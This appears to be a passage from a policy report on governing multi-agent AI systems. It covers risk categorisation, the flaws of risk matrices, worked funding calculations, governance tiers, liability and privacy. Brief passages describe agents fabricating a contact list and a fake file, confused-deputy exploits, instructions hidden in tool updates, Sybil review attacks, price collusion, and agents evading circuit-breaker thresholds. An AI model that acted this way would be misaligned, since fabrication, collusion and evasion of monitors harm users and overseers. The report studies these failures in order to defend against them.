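The catalyst view makes sense for fraud, because a victim loses the same amount whether one agent defrauded her or twenty did. It works less well for remedies. In the GTG-1002 campaign, each agent's task could look harmless, so a control that examined one agent at a time could miss the plan. The list would also lose some harms that none of the other 23 categories obviously covers, such as sellers' agents matching one another's prices or shopping agents jamming a website.

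The panel's comments show that the same worry can fall into several categories. Under misalignment, one expert described a growing ecosystem of narrow agents whose separate goals add up to economic damage. Another explained a concern about transparency by imagining 100 or 200 linked agents that nobody could audit. A third thought multi-agent risks could be a key mechanism behind the loss of human agency, which has its own category.

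This causes double counting when someone adds or compares the categories. Take three harms with invented yearly costs:

| Harm | Total cost | Part due to interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by agents | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Break-ins by agents | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| Overpricing by sellers' agents | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Total | $17 billion | $6 billion |

One analyst lists fraud at $10 billion, break-ins at $6 billion and "multi-agent risks" at $6 billion. Her total of $22 billion is $5 billion too high, because $5 billion of the multi-agent entry is already counted under fraud and break-ins. A second analyst, who sees interaction as a catalyst, enters only the $1 billion that fits nowhere else. A survey that averages their two entries for multi-agent risks gets $3.5 billion, a figure that neither analyst meant.

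A table like the one above avoids the problem because each harm has one row and interaction has its own column, which holds the quantity *E* from the membership test. The first column of figures shows a funder which harm is largest, and the total of the second shows the most harm that research on interaction could prevent. Both analysts could fill in this table without settling whether interaction is a risk or a catalyst.

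Overlapping categories can also split votes. An expert who fears swarms of agents that launch cyberattacks may name cyberattacks as a top concern and use her other two choices on something else. Combining the panel's probabilities also requires knowing how far the categories overlap. The experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no new precautions are taken. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if these were independent events at exactly 10% each, but 10% if they were 18 descriptions of the same event.

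### Why coloured matrices misorder risks

Many organisations rank risks with a matrix. They score likelihood and severity from 1 to 3, multiply the scores, and colour the result green, amber or red. For example:

| Yearly chance | Loss under $1 billion | $1–100 billion | Over $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Amber (3) | Red (6) | Red (9) |
| 5–50% | Green (2) | Amber (4) | Red (6) |
| Under 5% | Green (1) | Green (2) | Amber (3) |

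In an invented example, Risk A has a 90% chance each year of a $5 billion loss, so it is red. Risk B has a 0.5% chance each year of a $2 trillion loss, so it is amber. But B's expected loss is $10 billion a year, more than twice A's $4.5 billion.

The cells are too wide for a reliable ranking. In the middle cell, which is amber, the expected loss can be anything from $50 million (5% of $1 billion) to $50 billion (50% of $100 billion). A risk with a 51% chance of losing $1.1 billion is red, although its expected loss is about $560 million, roughly a ninetieth of the amber cell's maximum.

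The colours also depend on how finely someone divides the risks. Suppose there are 20 independent ways for agents to cause a $2 billion loss, each with a 4.5% yearly chance. All 20 are green if listed separately, but if they are listed as one risk, the yearly chance of at least one such loss is 60%, which is red.

Averages of severity scores have a similar fault, because they treat every step on the scale as equal. On the Delphi study's scale, a risk certain to do substantial harm has an average of 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. Yet the first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion. The study partly avoids this problem by also publishing the full spread of answers for each risk.

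Moving a boundary can change the result too. The researchers set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. A loss of $50 billion now falls between two levels.

A matrix can still help a team separate trivial risks from the rest in an afternoon. If each band covers a factor of ten, no band is open-ended, and the team adds the band numbers instead of multiplying them, then a risk that scores at least two points higher than another is always the larger one. To rank risks with closer scores, the team needs the actual numbers. MIT also offers a chart without cells, which plots each risk as a point by severity and likelihood, with a line to its position after precautions.

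### The same two risks, ranked by what a project achieves

A better method is to give each estimate a range, calculate the result from the central values, and then check whether any plausible value would change the ranking. Risks A and B show why the calculation should include more than expected loss. All the figures are still invented.

Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. The first would cut the expected loss from A by 1%, saving $45 million a year. The second would cut the expected loss from B by 0.1%, saving $10 million a year. A now ranks above B, although B has the larger expected loss.

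But A happens nearly every year, so companies have good reason to deal with it themselves. If they would have achieved 90% of the reduction in A without the funder, her money saves only $4.5 million, and B ranks first again.

| | Risk A | Risk B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | B |
| Saved by the project | $45 million | $10 million | A |
| Saved beyond what companies would do anyway | $4.5 million | $10 million | B |

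Only the last row answers the funder's question. According to the Delphi study, the risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. That would give B 69% of the effort regardless of what the projects could achieve. The study did not survey experts on how tractable each risk is, and it states that its ranking reflects only perceived danger.

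Its two scenarios come closest to providing such information. The experts estimated that pragmatic precautions would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points both for competitive dynamics, to 7%, and for dangerous capabilities, to 12%. This is weak evidence of tractability, because each expert imagined a personal set of precautions, and a risk that starts higher can fall by more percentage points.

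The next step is to vary the least certain estimate, the chance of B. If it is 0.05% a year, the project on B saves $1 million and A leads. If it is 5%, the project saves $100 million and B leads easily. B overtakes A at 0.225%. A range this wide is realistic for catastrophes. The panel's 21.5% over five years equals about 4.7% a year if the chance is the same every year. Some tournament estimates are well under 0.1% a year, though for a far deadlier event.

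The same calculation gives a turning point for each of the other estimates:

| Estimate | Central value | B leads if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of B | 0.5% | above 0.225% |
| Loss from B | $2 trillion | above $0.9 trillion |
| Project's cut in B | 0.1% | above 0.045% |
| Project's cut in A | 1% | below 2.2% |
| Share of A's cut that companies would make anyway | 90% | above 78% |

The chance of A is missing because it can't change the order. Even if A were certain, the project on it would save only $5 million.

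Changing one estimate at a time can make a ranking look too secure. B still leads if only the chance of B changes, to 0.3%, or if the only change is that companies would make 85% of A's cut anyway. But if both are true, A leads because it saves $6.75 million and B saves $6 million. The analyst should also test combinations of values that could plausibly occur together.

### When better evidence is worth buying

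More research helps the funder only if it could change her choice. Suppose she gives a 50% probability to B's yearly chance being 0.05%, 45% to its being 0.5%, and 5% to its being 5%. The average is still 0.5%, so B is still the better choice, with an average saving of $10 million. But there is a 50% probability that the true chance is 0.05%, in which case she would have saved $3.5 million more by choosing A. Knowing the true chance before choosing would therefore be worth half of that, or $1.75 million, for each year of savings.

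A real study would be less reliable. Suppose it tests whether the chance is 0.05% or something higher, and is right 80% of the time in either case. After a low result, the project on B would still save $4.6 million on average, because the result may be wrong and B may be much more likely. That is slightly more than the $4.5 million from A, so the funder would choose B whatever the result, and the study would be worth nothing to her. If the study were right 90% of the time, a low result would reduce B's average saving to $2.8 million. She would then switch to A, and the study would be worth about $850,000 for each year of savings.

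Delaying both projects for a year to get a perfect answer would also cost her about $10 million. The answer would save $1.75 million a year, so the delay pays off only if the savings continue for about six years. If she can change course later, it is better to start the project on B while the study runs.

The table of turning points shows what to study. Data on how often A happens would be the easiest to collect, but more of it can't affect the choice. Finding out what companies already plan to spend on A might take a few weeks, and the order would change if the true share were 70% instead of 90%. Estimating the chance of B may take years, and the estimate might still be too unreliable to matter.

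Companies may already have records of how many large groups of agents ran without incident. Estimates of how often such groups attack someone lack this count, and including it might change them by a factor of ten or more. A funder might do better to pay for access to these records than for another simulation.

Even if the evidence is poor, she should act on the ranking without further study if the same project ranks first throughout the plausible range, or if the projects are so close that choosing the wrong one would make little difference.

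### Extra weight for outcomes that nobody can undo

Some people would put B first even if its expected savings were lower, as long as its loss were permanent. The best argument for this is that people can learn from a reversible mistake and correct it. Suppose a government hands a service over to agents for ten years, with a 90% chance of gaining $1 billion a year and a 10% chance of losing $8 billion a year. If it can take the service back after one bad year, the expected gain is $8.2 billion. If it can't, the expected gain is only $1 billion.

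There is also an argument for giving large losses more than proportional weight. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. Under that assumption, one household that loses half its wealth suffers as much as 69 similar households that each lose 1%, although its loss equals only 50 of theirs in money. This justifies weighting each dollar of the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as a dollar of the small ones. For a household that loses 99% of its wealth, the weight is about 4.6.

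The main objection is that the severity estimate may already account for permanence. B's $2 trillion does, if it covers all the years in which people can't recover. Losses to future generations, if they count at all, also belong in that estimate.

Extra weight also makes the ranking depend more on the least reliable numbers. The chance of B is already uncertain by a factor of 100, and multiplying its loss by ten increases the effect of that uncertainty. A rule that gives extra weight to permanent losses should also apply to harms smaller than catastrophes, such as the death of one patient because a hospital's agents failed. Precautions can do permanent harm too, for instance by delaying a treatment that would have saved lives.

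The Delphi study had to make a choice of this kind when it defined its top level of severity. It put both a million deaths and permanent authoritarian rule on that level, but acknowledged that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. An analyst who accepts the higher figure could reasonably move power centralisation from fourth place to first.

The most transparent approach is to publish the unweighted ranking and state how much extra weight would change it. For example, if companies would do nothing about A, the project on A saves $45 million and the project on B saves $10 million, so B ranks first only if its losses get more than 4.5 times the usual weight. Under the logarithmic assumption, only a nearly total loss would justify that much weight.

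## Who is able to reduce each risk

A funder can act on almost any ranking of risks, because money can go to almost any project. Most other people who use a ranking have fewer options. Suppose errors among a supermarket's ordering agents cost it $2 million a year, and failures of the region's payment network cost everyone a total of $100 million a year. The supermarket could prevent half of its ordering errors, saving $1 million, but it can do almost nothing about the network. A regulator that can make payment companies keep spare capacity might prevent a fifth of the network losses, or $20 million, but it has no say in how the supermarket orders stock. The two should work on different risks first, even if they agree on how likely each risk is and how much it would cost.

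Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, provide a way to work out who can act. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and the Australian government published it in August. It divides settings into three governance tiers by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent.
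- Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under an agreed set of rules.
- In open environments, agents meet with neither a common governing organisation nor agreed rules.

A company's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, not on how capable they are. Companies can misjudge their tier. For example, a shop may build a service agent for human customers and control everything on its side, but once a customer sends an agent instead, the shop no longer controls every agent in the conversation.

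One example shows what changes between tiers. A hotel chain's purchasing agent needs 400 televisions, and another agent tells it that 400 refurbished sets are available, all working. The purchasing agent believes this, but nobody has tested the sets and many are broken.

### Inside one organisation

Suppose first that the other agent manages the chain's own storeroom and has misread "booked for testing" as "tested". Without anyone else's permission, the chain can read both agents' logs, find the mistake, send the televisions back and correct the stock record before other agents rely on it.

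Agents can come to accept another agent's error as fact. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

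Another characteristic failure is the confused deputy, in which an agent without permission to do something gets an agent with permission to do it. For example, the storeroom agent, which can't spend money, might ask the purchasing agent to order testing equipment. If the purchasing agent assumes someone has approved the request and places the order, the chain's spending rules have failed even though neither agent broke into anything.

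Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass information in a fixed form rather than free text. If the form had a field for the test date, the purchasing agent would have found it empty and asked about it. They also recommend checking permission at every important action, not just at the start of a task, to guard against confused deputies. The organisation can also check the final result against the original request, and make sure shutting down one agent shuts down any others it started.

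Adding a second model as a checker may help less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. At that rate, a checker that is wrong on half of the questions the first agent gets wrong will confirm about 30% of the first agent's errors.

Human reviewers have limits too, because agents can produce decisions faster than people can examine them. An organisation can measure these limits by planting known errors among the decisions. If its reviewers catch 45 out of 50 in a quiet week but only 20 out of 50 in a busy one, it needs more reviewers or slower agents.

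Some problems remain even when one company has full authority. Nobody has a reliable method for testing a whole system of agents before it goes into use. Conventional risk assessment also requires a list of everything a system will do, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent, so companies tend to either restrict such agents to narrow tasks or never approve them. A single company has only partial control over two other problems. Oversight depends on models that reason in language people can read, which their developers decide, and companies rarely tell one another about failures they discover internally.

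An organisation may also fail to use its authority in time, as OpenAI did when it missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face suffered the damage but had no authority over the agents. The tier therefore shows who could have prevented a harm, not necessarily who suffered it.

### Under shared rules

Now suppose the televisions belong to an independent seller on a marketplace that both companies have joined. The seller's agent says it has tested them, and the chain's agent pays $20,000. The chain can no longer correct the mistake by itself. It can't read the other agent's logs to find out whether the claim was a lie or a misunderstanding, and it can't take the money back.

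If its rules allow it, the marketplace can still hold the payment for a few days, require the seller to produce a record of the tests, send the dispute to an arbitrator, or suspend the seller. A digital signature on the test record would prevent the seller from later denying what it claimed, but would not prove that the tests took place.

Misunderstandings are more likely between companies because their agents may use the same words differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer and a supplier exchange a form with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The fixed form that worked inside one company fails here because the two companies never agreed on what its fields meant.

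An agent may also commit its principal to a deal that the principal no longer allows. In another of their examples, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. By the time anyone notices, the seller may have shipped the goods.

Better design of the buyer's agent would prevent some of this, but many of the measures have to come from the shared framework. The framework's agreement can define terms, name arbitrators and require joint tests. Its technical infrastructure can verify identities, keep a log that nobody can secretly alter, and have both agents restate the deal's terms before it becomes final.

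Companies will not adopt every useful measure voluntarily. Sellers gain when their agents keep prices high, so Reid and colleagues would have the marketplace require sellers to monitor their agents for collusion. But the marketplace may also gain from high prices. In the earlier drinks example, sales revenue rose from $1,700 under competition to $1,720 under the cartel, so a marketplace that takes a percentage of sales would earn slightly more under the cartel. A competition authority therefore has reason to check the marketplace's monitoring.

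Incompatible technology is another obstacle. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google support different standards for agent identity, companies that use their products may be unable to share a log or verify one another's agents, and no institution has clear responsibility for connecting the systems. Independent companies also have few places to test their agents together. A company can simulate other companies' agents in its own tests, but the results will depend on how well it guesses what the real ones do.

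### On the open internet

In the third version, the purchasing agent finds the televisions on an unfamiliar website. An agent there says the televisions all work and points to 300 favourable reviews by other agents. The same seller controls all the agents that wrote them. After the chain pays, the website disappears.

This time there is no shared authority to hold the payment, hear the dispute or suspend the seller. The chain may not even be able to find out whom to sue, in which case the courts are of little use.

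| Remedy for the false claim | Own storeroom | Marketplace | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read both agents' logs | Yes | Only if the rules require sharing | No |
| Reverse the deal | Chain can do it alone | Through the marketplace | Only if the seller or a payment company agrees |
| Stop the other agent from trading | Yes | Marketplace can suspend it | No |
| Limit what the purchasing agent may spend | Yes | Yes | Yes |

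These differences affect which precautions are worth paying for. Suppose that 2% of such claims are false and make the goods worthless, and that the chain recovers 80% of its money on the marketplace but only 10% on the open internet. The expected loss on a $20,000 order is then $80 on the marketplace and $360 on the open internet. If an independent inspection costs $200 and always detects the problem, it is worth buying only for orders on the open internet. The share of false claims is probably higher there too, which would make inspection more worthwhile.

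The seller with 300 reviews carried out a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook had over 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners, which works out to nearly 90 agents per owner. Owning many agents isn't fraud, but on such a network the number of agents recommending something is almost meaningless.

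Harm can also spread between agents that never interact. Many agents use tools, such as price-comparison services, from public directories. If an attacker hides instructions in an update to a popular tool, those instructions may reach agents at dozens of companies that have no dealings with one another.

A company can respond by restricting its agents to narrow tasks and approved services, capping their spending, and having them treat everything they read as information rather than instructions. Or it can give them more freedom and have them look for counterparties that follow the same voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues call the second approach polycentric governance because many independent bodies would each supply part of it.

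A transaction can also belong to two tiers. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. If the hotel chain pays through a card network, the network's rules may let it dispute the payment, even though no rules covered the conversation with the seller's agent. Choosing how to pay may therefore protect the chain more than trying to judge whether a stranger's agent is honest.

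Most of the open problems in this tier need collective action. Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service, issues certificates that browsers use to verify websites, but agents have no widely trusted equivalent. Even if they did, it would be hard to tell everyone when an agent's credentials were no longer valid. According to Reid and colleagues, no reputation system in use both resists fake identities and corrects for agents' tendency to pass on more praise than criticism. Stopping a failure that crosses several platforms would also take joint action, and an operator that tried it alone might be liable for the business it interrupted.

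The evidence is weakest for this tier, where several of the failures come from simulations or theory. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents, so most companies should probably begin with their own agents. The framework also leaves out dealings between two consumers' personal agents, where no organisation governs either side and a household may have nobody who can configure its agent safely.

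### Five areas for action

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) mainly covers measures that no single company can supply. This memo, announced on 2 September, grew out of a workshop that the Foundation held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. According to the Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), 40 experts attended. The memo lists five areas for action.

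Model registries and standard IDs for agents would help investigators trace an action to whoever is responsible. A marketplace can require IDs from its members, but IDs on the open internet would have to come from an issuer that everyone trusts.

**Evaluate.** Developers and independent testers would examine how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude, fight or manipulate one another.

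Automatic monitoring systems would watch for trouble and contain it as fast as agents act. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) argues that monitoring must cover groups as well as individual agents, especially for incidents with no single point of failure. Only a party that can see the whole group, such as a marketplace operator, can monitor it this way.

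Organisations would share reports of incidents before these grow into wider failures. An article in AI Frontiers (2026) proposes a related measure, "model deployment cards" that would report how agents behave after release. These could supply some of the missing data on ordinary use.

**Incentivise.** Governments, insurers and large customers would use liability, premiums and purchasing rules to reward careful behaviour.

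The areas depend on one another. For example, a court can't hold anyone liable for an agent it can't trace. Identification therefore deserves early attention, even though an ID doesn't prevent harm by itself.

Choosing incentives is harder. Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* favoured deciding in advance who is responsible for each stage of an agent's life, for instance through strict liability. Under strict liability, the responsible party pays for harm even if it was not careless. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, mentions proposals to reduce liability for companies that log and disclose what their agents do.

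Strict liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but it may also discourage the company from keeping records that a victim could use in court. Reducing liability for companies that keep logs makes them less reluctant to do so. Suppose a company expects to pay $1 million a year in damages, and logging costs $200,000 a year. If logging cuts its liability by 40%, the company saves $200,000 overall and will keep logs. Victims, however, receive $400,000 less in compensation, which leaves them worse off unless the logs prevent enough harm to make up for it.

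### Deciding when to intervene

A threshold for intervention is a level of activity or harm at which someone must act, for example by pausing a market. The memo's title mentions thresholds, but the Foundation's summary gives no figures and doesn't specify who would act when a threshold is reached. Schwab, Gomez and colleagues (2026) address a narrower question in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, arguing that thresholds can identify the incidents that require countries to coordinate on containment and response.

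Setting a threshold means trading off false alarms against missed emergencies. Suppose a marketplace has one dangerous cascade among its agents each year, along with many harmless rushes. A sensitive trigger misses 5% of cascades and causes 30 needless pauses a year, while a less sensitive one misses 30% and causes two. Each needless pause costs $100,000.

| Loss from a missed cascade | Yearly cost, sensitive trigger | Yearly cost, less sensitive trigger |
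|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $3.25 million | $1.7 million |
| $50 million | $5.5 million | $15.2 million |

The sensitive trigger is the better choice only if a missed cascade costs more than about $11 million. Suppose a cascade costs $50 million, but the marketplace, which pays for every pause, bears only $5 million of that. The marketplace will choose the less sensitive trigger, even though the sensitive one would save society almost $10 million a year. A regulator therefore has reason to set the threshold itself or make the marketplace pay for more of the damage.

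Thresholds based on the number of agents also depend on what counts as one agent, and Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* reports that there is no consensus on what "agentic AI" means. If a rule applied to groups of more than 1,000 agents, an operator could describe 5,000 copies of a program as the parts of one agent. Amounts of money, transactions per second and access to critical systems would be harder to redefine.

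Reid and colleagues recommend that a platform hide the exact trigger for its circuit breakers, so that agents can't learn to stay just below it. But then honest companies can't plan for the trigger either. As a compromise, the platform could publish the kinds of behaviour that lead to a pause and keep the exact numbers secret.

### What laws and standards require

Risks from interaction between agents are most clearly linked to binding law in the European Union. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, describe the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as the first governance framework to acknowledge these risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but the code sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz expected European standards to replace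 the code by 2027.

The code is written for model developers, so it doesn't cover how a marketplace should settle a dispute between two companies' agents. It is also unsettled how the Act applies to groups of agents, a question that Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Mila institute in Quebec, has researched.

Standards and official guidance cover more of the measures, but mostly without legal force. Compliance with AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires detailed logging. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing risks from agents, including traceable identity, auditability and multi-agent stability. A company can follow such principles voluntarily, or a large customer can make them binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

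Ordinary contract, competition and data protection law still applies to the people and companies behind agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out how many of these general rules apply to what agents do. Shared agent IDs, joint testing and logs that span several companies still seem largely voluntary, so a company shouldn't assume that its counterparties have adopted them.

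### The cost to privacy and open access

Agent IDs and monitoring make agents easier to hold to account, but they also reveal private information about the people who use the agents. If a woman's agent uses the same ID everywhere, a pharmacy, a bookshop and a travel site could combine their records of what she buys. Shared logs also put companies at risk, because a rival that sees enough of an agent's negotiations can estimate the highest price the agent will accept.

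Selective disclosure reduces this exposure by letting an agent prove that its principal has enough money for a purchase without revealing the bank balance. Organisations can also share warnings instead of raw data. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by Swift, the banking network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer records.

These techniques don't remove the conflict entirely. An agent could use a different ID on every site, which would stop the sites from combining their records. But a seller banned from one site could then join the next with a clean history. An organization could link the IDs and reveal the link only when there is evidence of fraud, but people would have to trust it, and its records would be a valuable target for criminals.

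One remedy for Sybil attacks is to give each person a single root credential, based on a state document, a phone number or a bank card, but this could deny some people access to agents. If 10 million people wanted to use agents and 3% of them had none of these proofs, the check would shut out 300,000 people, many of them probably poor or recent migrants. It could also exclude people who run agents on their own computers, because commercial platforms can issue IDs to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to anyone else's.

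How much privacy and access an ID requirement sacrifices depends on what agents need the ID for. An agent that reads a public timetable can do little harm, so requiring its principal's identity would sacrifice both for almost no benefit. An agent that sells $20,000 worth of televisions can do considerable harm, and its principal would normally have to give a name anyway. A sensible rule would leave reading anonymous, allow small purchases under an ID that differs from site to site, and require a verified principal for large sales. Fraudsters might respond by splitting large sales into small ones, so the threshold for verification should apply to an agent's total sales over a month.
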